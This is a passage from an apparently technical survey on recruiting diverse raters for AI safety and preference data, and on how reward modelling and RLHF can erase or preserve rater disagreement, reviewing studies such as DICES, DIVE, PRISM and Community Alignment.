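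That doesn't necessarily mean ordinary people care less about safety. The experts were applying a standard, since they write the guidelines that raters usually follow. A majority vote also marks a conversation as safe even when 45 percent of the crowd objects to it. If the developer flagged every conversation that at least a third of the raters called unsafe, the crowd would look stricter.

### Group differences and chance

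Any two groups of raters will differ a little by luck. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for differences that luck can't easily explain, using a ratio:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The researchers measure agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a similar statistic that pairs each member with people outside the group. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. To test an index, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, which keeps each person's labels together but assigns them to a random group, and recalculate it. If hardly any of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

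These are some of the results for the 350 DICES conversations.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
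| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender mattered by itself. After a correction for testing many groups, only the index for the nine White men remained significant. They agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", while the ratio for the whole pool was about two to one.

Even the most cohesive groups in the table have an alpha below 0.25, so their members disagree a great deal. The Asian women agreed with each other less than with raters outside their group, so a developer who recruited nine Asian women to learn what Asian women think would get quite different opinions from them.

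Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive 4,554 social media posts were. Region clearly mattered in this dataset. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. The index was highest, at 2.23, for people over 50 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), but even they agreed little with each other (0.137). Their index is high because their agreement with everyone else was lower still, at 0.061.

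*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied a multilevel model to 101,286 ratings from both parts of DICES. The model estimates demographic effects while accounting for each rater's personal tendency and each conversation's baseline. Otherwise, one harsh rater's labels on 350 conversations would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence that her whole group is harsh.

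Race and gender had no clear effects separately, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. Differences between individual raters and between conversations accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4 percent. Demographics may help explain why some raters are stricter than others, but they add little information for a developer who already knows how strict each rater is.

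Averages can also hide sharp divisions over particular items. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The researchers chose it as an illustration, so it is probably not typical, but a safety team would want to know about the disagreement even if the two groups agreed on almost everything else.

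### Harmful images and thirty demographic groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected similar ratings for AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. They recruited 637 raters through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. The raters were divided about evenly among 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, answering both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?"

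The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores an image as more harmful than a rater from the second. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with nearly 32,000 responses, even a value of 0.503 can be significant. The generation gap is too small to matter in practice. The gaps shrink when people guess how others would react, which supports the earlier worry that asking raters about "most people" hides what a minority feels.

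Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the group association index, which was 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters and 1.30 for Black millennials, but only 1.06 for Black Gen X raters and 1.04 for Gen Z as a whole. A quota for young people, or for Black people, could therefore miss the groups with the most distinctive views.

To see how this might affect a safety review, the researchers simulated panels of five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias-related images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. The researchers repeated the draw 100 times and counted only images that showed this difference at least half the time. Repeating the draw protects against chance less than it seems to, because each image has about 32 ratings and only six or so come from any one ethnic group. Drawing five from the same six mostly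 returns the same people, so it can't show whether a different set of Black raters would have flagged the same images.

The diverse pool also flagged many bias-related images that raters trained on a safety policy had passed, whereas in DICES the experts were stricter. This is partly because of how the images were selected. Contest participants submitted images they considered unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to those that split the policy raters, especially where most of them had judged the image safe. That selection makes the policy raters look lenient. But two automated safety classifiers, which were not used in the selection, also missed many of the bias-related images.

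### Conversations that people chose themselves

Unlike DICES and DIVE, where researchers chose what people would judge, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) let 1,500 people start their own conversations with 21 language models. The researchers recruited the participants, who were born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. The team drew samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and recruited separately in 33 other countries so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

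The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two about any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what made a reply good, so this was descriptive labelling. They collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

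Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered (averages between 86 and 89). They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies, so a developer can't safely replace labels on actual replies with a questionnaire about values.

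PRISM shows better than DICES what people want to discuss with a chatbot, because its participants chose their own topics. Some groups raised certain topics more often, but every topic attracted a wide mix of people. However, two participants almost never judged the same reply. If Brazilians gave lower scores than Canadians, they might have had stricter standards, asked harder questions or received worse answers. PRISM links every rating to a person, so researchers can study individual habits, but they can't see how opinion divides on a given item, as they can with DICES.

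### When all the replies share one outlook

Even a perfectly representative pool can only choose among the replies it sees. If none of four replies discloses that an AI wrote it, Carla can't express her objection by picking one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grieving user. Some people would want the chatbot to mention their faith and others would prefer a secular answer, but if the model only produces secular answers, no number of labels will reveal the first preference.

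Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how common the problem is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched the national populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a wish for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four replies to each. One reply was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers had the same model write the other three, two that took opposite sides on a question of values and one that was balanced.

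Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and participation. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension, and a person's position was the average of their scores.

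People in every country spread widely around the middle, and the countries looked much alike. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, score the answers. In English, the answers from all 21 fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions, which is the paper's basis for saying that the models match 41 percent of human preferences. The models stayed mostly in the same corner in French, Italian and Portuguese, but some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The newest models tested date from early 2025.

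The 41 percent figure covers only the choices people made when they passed over Llama's default reply. Americans picked the default 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, all above the 25 percent that random choice among four replies would give. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 59 percent of people dislike what chatbots tell them. When Zhang and colleagues included the default choices, positions moved towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

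Some of the spread between people must also be noise. Participants saw about 14 requests each across the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were split evenly. Excluding the default choices leaves a typical American with fewer than three choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the other three replies, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Across a country, those averages would form a single peak centred on "balanced", roughly the shape the researchers found. People surely weren't choosing at random, but correlating one half of each person's choices with the other half would show how much of the variation is stable.

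The finding about the models doesn't depend on this. Developers usually get candidate replies by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four replies produced this way contained at least one traditional reply, and 30 percent contained at least one survival-oriented reply. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably raise these percentages, because different wording can express the same values.

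### Making the replies differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply in a set makes similar replies less likely to be included. They ask one model to write all four replies at once and tell it that the replies should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither.

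They then tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. For the opening messages in PRISM, they compared three sources of replies: one Llama model run repeatedly, the 21 models used in PRISM, and one Llama model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers, for example, the more traditional reply. The researchers trained a model on these choices, then checked how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies more traditional than the original model's. These are the results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, where 50 percent means that it learned nothing.

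| Value to learn | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The small model learned far more from the replies of one model told to vary its values than from the replies of 21 models that happened to share the same values. The gains were smaller with some other methods, and in one case the result reversed. When the researchers only put ten example choices in the small model's prompt, it learned survival values slightly worse from the single model's replies (42.8 percent) than from the 21 models' replies (49.4 percent).

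GPT-4o, not people, supplied the labels in this experiment. It applied one value with near-perfect consistency, whereas people also weigh tone, length and accuracy, and they change their minds. The experiment shows that ordinary candidate replies lack the differences a model would need to learn from, but it didn't test how well a model would learn from human raters if the replies had those differences.

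Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The 3,603 raters came through a data-labelling company. They are separate from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey but live in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so unlike PRISM, the dataset shows how raters' opinions differ on the same replies. Raters also explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons.

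### How much demographics explain

Recruiting raters by age, gender and ethnicity makes sense if these traits correlate with differences in judgment. DICES and DIVE suggest that they do, on average. But inferring an individual's judgments from their group's average is an ecological fallacy.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps predict that person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans gave to online comments. Their basic model learned each rater's habits from that person's own labels, about 22 on average. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. A third had the same component but assigned people to groups at random, so any advantage of the second over the third would have to come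 from real demographic information.

There was no significant advantage for any group. On a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, the predictions for women scored 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with their real group and 62.4 with a random one. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This is good evidence that demographics add little once a developer has seen a couple of dozen of someone's labels. Demographics could still be useful for choosing people who haven't labelled anything yet, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can help as a starting guess. They didn't test race, which had the largest effect in DIVE, or combinations of traits. The comments in their study covered toxicity in general, and they expect group membership to matter more when the content is about the group. They cite earlier work in which LGBTQ raters found homophobic content more toxic than other raters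 did.

The DIVE figures fit these results better than they first appear to. The value of 0.57 means that, given one Black and one White rater, someone who used race to guess which of them gave the higher score would be right 57 percent of the time instead of 50. If the scores followed a bell curve, the gap between the group averages would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, and race would account for about 1.5 percent of the variation across two equally large groups. This difference is real and may matter for some images, but nearly all the variation is among raters of the same race.

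Demographic descriptions also give AI models only a rough guide to people's judgments. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to rate images as a member of a given group, its scores correlated with that group's at 0.23, up from 0.02 without the description. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that such profiles can reduce raters to stereotypes, citing Orlikowski and colleagues' study and its 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*.

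A developer can therefore fill every demographic quota and still miss important differences in outlook. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may disagree about whether a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI, and a pool that matches the census might include very few people who share Carla's view. It would make more sense to ask candidates a few questions about the issue, or have them label a small pilot set, and then recruit enough people with each outlook. Demographic quotas are still a useful check against leaving out whole groups, particularly for content like the lynching conversation.

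### Who is missing from the pool

Large pools draw on people who sign up for online work. PRISM's participants all spoke English and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Only 10 percent of them were unfamiliar with language models. DIVE included only men and women because Prolific couldn't supply enough people of other genders for every group.

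Zhang and colleagues wanted raters who resembled the users of generative AI in each country, which is a narrower aim than resembling the population, but they met several obstacles. Many people over 55 struggled with the labelling software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of raters were men and only 4 percent were over 55. All raters needed some English, even those who labelled in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked the explanations had to be able to read them.

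Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment, then selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. They couldn't balance education. In France, 50 percent of all raters had at least some graduate education, as did 48 percent of the balanced subset. They warn against treating these subsets as fully representative.

Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey practice by defining the target population, recruiting through several channels and giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Weighting makes estimates less precise. Suppose people without a degree make up 60 percent of a population but 15 percent of a pool. Each of their labels must then count four times, and each of the others about half. A pool of 1,000 then gives an estimate about as precise as one from 390 randomly chosen people. Weighting can't correct for groups that are missing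 from the pool entirely. It also assumes that the few members of a group who joined think like those who didn't, which is doubtful when joining requires English, spare time and comfort with software.

### Telling dissent from carelessness

A diverse pool will contain some people with unusual views and some who aren't paying attention, and both disagree with the majority. Aroyo and colleagues say they still can't fully tell the two groups apart.

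The DICES team looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues report that the screening also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, although someone inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing that rater. Flagging disagreement is risky in a dataset meant to capture different views, since a person with a rare but sincere opinion will disagree with nearly everyone. Identical labels can also be sincere, if a rater believes that chatbots should be free to say anything.

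The screening also changed the make-up of the pool. Going by the DICES figures from before and after, it removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been less careful. But if the screening removed some raters who sincerely disagreed, it distorted the comparisons between groups that DICES was built to make.

Tests that don't involve values are safer for screening raters. In the training phase for Community Alignment, about one task in eleven was an attention test in which only one reply was relevant to the request. Choosing an offer of a Mediterranean cruise in response to a request for a school essay doesn't reflect a minority opinion. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two of these tests. They also had staff judge the quality of raters' written explanations, and in total they removed more than 350 people. An explanation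 can show that a rater had a thoughtful reason for an odd choice, but because explanations had to be in English, a reviewer could mistake weak English for carelessness.

Raters' repeated behaviour also gives evidence of stable habits. Chen and colleagues studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. A classifier given one answer and its explanation identified the right person 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Given the average of 50 explained answers, it was right 96 percent of the time. Habits that are hard to see in a single label thus become clear over many, so a developer should judge a rater on dozens of items. But some of the habits were only matters of writing style, such as the length of the explanations.

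Because no screening rule is fully reliable, rejected labels are worth keeping. DICES and DIVE both include the rejected raters in the published data, so other researchers can check whether a difference between groups disappears when those raters' labels are included.

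## Training methods that keep rater disagreement

Even if a developer recruits a varied pool of raters and keeps every dissenting label, standard training can still produce a chatbot that gives almost everyone the same reply. This training turns a split among raters into a small difference between two replies' scores, then adjusts the chatbot to favour the higher-scoring reply, often so strongly that it gives that reply almost every time.

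### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer reply A, which comforts the user without disclosing that it comes from an AI, and 40 percent prefer reply B, which does disclose it. Most reward models learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

share of raters preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model still holds all the information at this point, because anyone can work back from that gap to a 60–40 split.

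The split disappears during reinforcement learning. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain, this step adjusts the chatbot to maximize

average score − penalty strength × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started. Developers include the penalty so that the chatbot doesn't drift towards strange replies that happen to score well. With two replies, the maximum lies where

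odds of A after training = odds of A before training × 1.5^(1 / penalty strength)

The 1.5 is 0.6 / 0.4. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the odds before training are 1 to 1, and the results are as follows.

| Penalty strength | Odds of A after training | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

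Giving A 98 percent of the time instead of 60 percent raises the average score by about 0.15 and the distance by about 0.58. With a penalty strength of 1, the penalty rises by about 0.58, far more than the score. With a strength of 0.1, it rises by only about 0.058, so the chatbot does better overall by nearly always giving A.

A strength of 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the starting model was evenly balanced. If it had offered A 90 percent of the time, the odds of A would have risen from 9 to 13.5, and the chatbot would have given A 93 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that the starting model's bias carries over to the chatbot in this way even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the chatbot give A every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in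 which minority preferences practically vanish.

Recruiting more raters doesn't prevent this. A thousand raters would estimate the 60 percent figure more precisely than ten, but the chatbot would still give A 98 percent of the time. Merging the labels by majority vote first would make this worse by exaggerating the gap.

This may be what the developer wants in prescriptive labelling, but in descriptive labelling it means the chatbot leaves out a view that two in five raters hold.

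Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. The chatbot's best strategy is then to give each reply with probability proportional to e^(score), which restores the 60–40 split from any starting point. In tests on two small language models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and its reward model by 29 and 41 percent. This doesn't show that the replies reflected human opinion any better, because the comparison was with the reward model rather than with people. With a perfect match, chance would also determine whether a distressed user learned that they were talking to an AI.

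### Hidden differences and the Borda count

With more than two replies, each score also depends on the alternatives that raters saw. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count when the reward model isn't given something that affects the labels, such as who gave them. This voting rule takes the share of raters who prefer a reply to each alternative and averages those shares. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and that every pair of replies comes up equally often.

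Suppose there is also a reply C, which opens by disclosing that it comes from an AI but is rather cold, and that 60 percent of raters rank the replies A, B, C while the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Including C has given B the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind, nobody ranks C first, and 60 percent of raters still prefer A to B. Whoever chooses the candidate replies therefore has some control over the result, even with a perfectly representative pool of raters.

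Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for rewarding such misreporting. A crowdworker paid by the task has little reason to misreport, but an organized group might if it expected its labels to shape a popular chatbot. This is a problem for companies that want raters to settle questions of value by voting, as a small legislature would.

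But they also prove that the scores rank replies by how much people value them on average if raters' departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. Careless errors may roughly fit that description, but differences in values don't, because they are tied to particular replies. Carla's objection, for example, is to replies that don't disclose an AI.

### Strength of preference

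Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of the users who give feedback have high incomes, and that people value the two possible replies as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average |
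|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Leaves it out | 7 | 2 | 6.0 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving strong preferences their full weight could be dangerous, because it would favour people with extreme views.

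Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the average value that users would get from the best possible chatbot, divided by what they get from the trained one, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that training could deliver as little as half the achievable value. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

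(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10. More reliable raters make the problem worse because a person with a slight preference and a person with a strong one then both make the same choice nearly every time.

For example, the information is lost in a population with β equal to 5 where about 20 percent of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special reply, while the majority chooses the other reply only 62 percent of the time. Across the whole population, every comparison splits 50–50. The special reply is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but it can't be identified from the labels.

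Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. The distortion can grow exponentially once the penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting model. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It drops the scores and looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote.

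Nash learning doesn't preserve disagreement. Without a penalty, it would give A every time in the 60–40 example, because A wins the vote. It would also give A in the three-reply example, where a Borda count picks B. It protects users' average satisfaction, which is a different goal from letting the minority's view appear. The results above also describe worst cases. The exponential result depends on raters comparing a very different mix of replies from the one the starting model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match.

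### Why raters split and what reward models learn from it

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how often and why raters disagree in real preference data. They obtained the individual raters' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been published only in merged form. Jha also analysed MultiPref, and HelpSteer2 has three to five raters per pair of replies. Not counting slight preferences, raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures come from the 2025 conference version of the study, which first appeared in 2024.

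The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
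| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to individual preferences, but many of these preferences concern length and layout. A developer who wants to preserve differences in values would find them mainly in disagreements about safety and refusals, which are rare in HelpSteer2.

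Even when a disagreement has a sensible explanation, the raters might label the same pair differently a week later. The study has no repeat ratings, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about what caused the disagreements (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as individual preference is probably momentary uncertainty.

Their finding about reward models is firmer. They trained a small model on HelpSteer2's merged scores and measured the gap it predicted between the scores of two replies. The gap averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The model therefore scored divisive pairs more like clear wins than ties. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label didn't solve the problem either. The size of the gap predicted which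 pairs divided people no better than guessing.

AI judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, one declared a winner on 73.8 percent of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1 percent of pairs where they agreed. When raters disagreed about a pair in which one reply complied and the other refused, the judge chose the reply that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both replies refused, it strongly favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help. A company that tests its chatbot with such a judge could penalize a cautious policy that many people support.

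### Soft labels and sets of reward models

The simplest way to keep a split between raters is to train on a soft label, such as 0.6 for A when 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model's error is then smallest when it predicts 0.6. Training on all the individual labels has the same effect in theory. But reinforcement learning can still erase the split afterwards.

A single score per reply also can't fit every set of splits, because the gaps between scores have to add up. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, the gaps are 0.41 and 2.20. The gap between A and C must then be 2.61, which implies that 93 percent prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60 percent, no set of scores can match all three splits, however carefully the developer records the labels.

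Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train a small set of reward models. For any pair of replies, they want the share of models that prefer one to the other to match the share of raters who do, which they call pairwise calibration. In the earlier example with three replies, five reward models would be enough, with three ranking the replies A, B, C and two ranking them B, C, A. Together, these models reproduce every percentage in the Borda table.

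The training procedure adds one reward model at a time, each trained on the error left by the previous ones, and then adjusts the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close, and its size depends on the accuracy required, not the number of raters. In experiments, such sets matched raters' splits better than any single reward model that always names a winner could. For a 60–40 split, a single model of that kind is off by at least 0.4.

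The method doesn't require rater identities, so it can be used on most existing datasets. Without them, however, it can't identify the real groups of raters. If half the raters prefer disclosure and half prefer short replies, the percentages are the same whether those halves contain the same people or different people. Each reward model in the set therefore represents a consistent viewpoint that helps explain the data, but not necessarily one that any rater holds.

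Each reward model then trains its own version of the chatbot. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the versions:

- The system can show the user several versions' answers, or combine them into one.
- It can use the version that best fits the user's stated preference.
- It can pick a version at random, in proportion to the weights.

Random choice suits story writing better than crisis support. Showing several answers would work for political advice, but someone who hasn't slept and feels hopeless shouldn't have to compare four replies. Of the three, letting users choose seems the most sensible way to address Carla's objection, although it doesn't help people who never learn that the setting exists.

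Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can, without losing much accuracy, leave out reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. This removes some dangerous views, but the rate of disagreement can't distinguish them from rare, reasonable convictions.

### Predicting what each rater would say

When a dataset records who gave each label, a model can learn the raters' individual standards. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani and colleagues, 2022) treats predicting each rater's labels as a separate task, using a shared network with one output per rater. For the reply to the sleepless user, the outputs would be Anna's "good practice", Ben's "weak" and Carla's "potentially harmful", and the developer could merge them later by any rule. However, training each output takes many labels from its rater, and the model has no output for people who didn't label the training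 data.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict how each rater would label a text, using what it has learned about the rater and the rater's demographic group. The developer then picks a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. A jury of twelve passes a reply that doesn't disclose the use of an AI if Carla and people like her have three seats, but objects if they have seven. The developer could give half the seats to a group that makes up 5 percent of the pool when a question mainly affects that group. But the model's predictions for the group would be based on few labels, and the jurors never see the item themselves.

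In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compare jury learning with their own system, DEM-MoE. DEM-MoE is a mixture of experts, a model that contains several specialized subnetworks. For each prediction, a selector uses the text, the rater and the rater's demographic group to pass the input to the two or three subnetworks that seem most suitable.

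Tests of DEM-MoE on five datasets measured how far its predictions were from each rater's actual score. On a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 raters, DEM-MoE was the most accurate system for every demographic group. It also did well on offensive language and on communication between doctors and patients. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on toxicity.

DEM-MoE performed worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on the 350 DICES conversations, the only chatbot data in the comparison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between demographics and ratings in that dataset. Even where DEM-MoE performed better, demographic information may not be the reason, because the other systems also differed in design. A better test would be to give DEM-MoE randomly assigned groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their models.

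*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of four reward models without identifying the raters, who compared clips of simulated robots moving. Across six movement tasks, robots trained with the mixture scored 84.3 on average, against 77.4 with a single reward model of the same design. The two methods performed about the same with labels from 10 people. When the labels came from 100 people, with no more labels in total, the single model did much worse and the mixture hardly changed.

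This suggests that a more diverse pool can make standard training worse, and that a better method can prevent this. But the evidence comes from robotics, where people probably disagree more about smoothness and speed than about ethics. PrefMoE also sets its mixture based only on the clip, so each clip gets a single score. If two people disagree about a clip on principle, that score has to be a compromise between their views.

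### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can also predict how much raters will differ about a reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to output an average score and a standard deviation. The predicted share of raters preferring A is then

Φ((average for A − average for B) / √(variance for A + variance for B))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A 60–40 split fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, but it fits a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4 equally well. The first describes two similar replies and the second describes one that some people love and others hate. A single pair's win rate can't distinguish them, so the model has to rely on patterns across many comparisons.

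Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained the reward models without this information. They then took harmful replies produced by prompts designed to get round safety training, and measured how often each model scored them higher than safe replies.

| Reward model | Chose the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
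|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using a cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, using a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each reply cautiously, by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted scores, and not from predicting a spread alone. For value-laden labels, this comes close to giving a small minority a veto. That would help when the minority notices a danger that others miss, but it would give the same power to a few prejudiced raters who object to a harmless reply about same-sex couples.

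Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also training on ties and on whether raters found the preferred reply slightly or much better. They tested how well models identified pairs with strong disagreement, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the best Bradley–Terry model they trained scored 0.458, the earlier spread model 0.549 and theirs 0.615. Their model also predicted which reply raters preferred as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the full distribution of scores reached 0.648. These are useful gains, but given one divisive pair and one uncontroversial pair, such a model would still pick the wrong one as divisive more than a third of the time.

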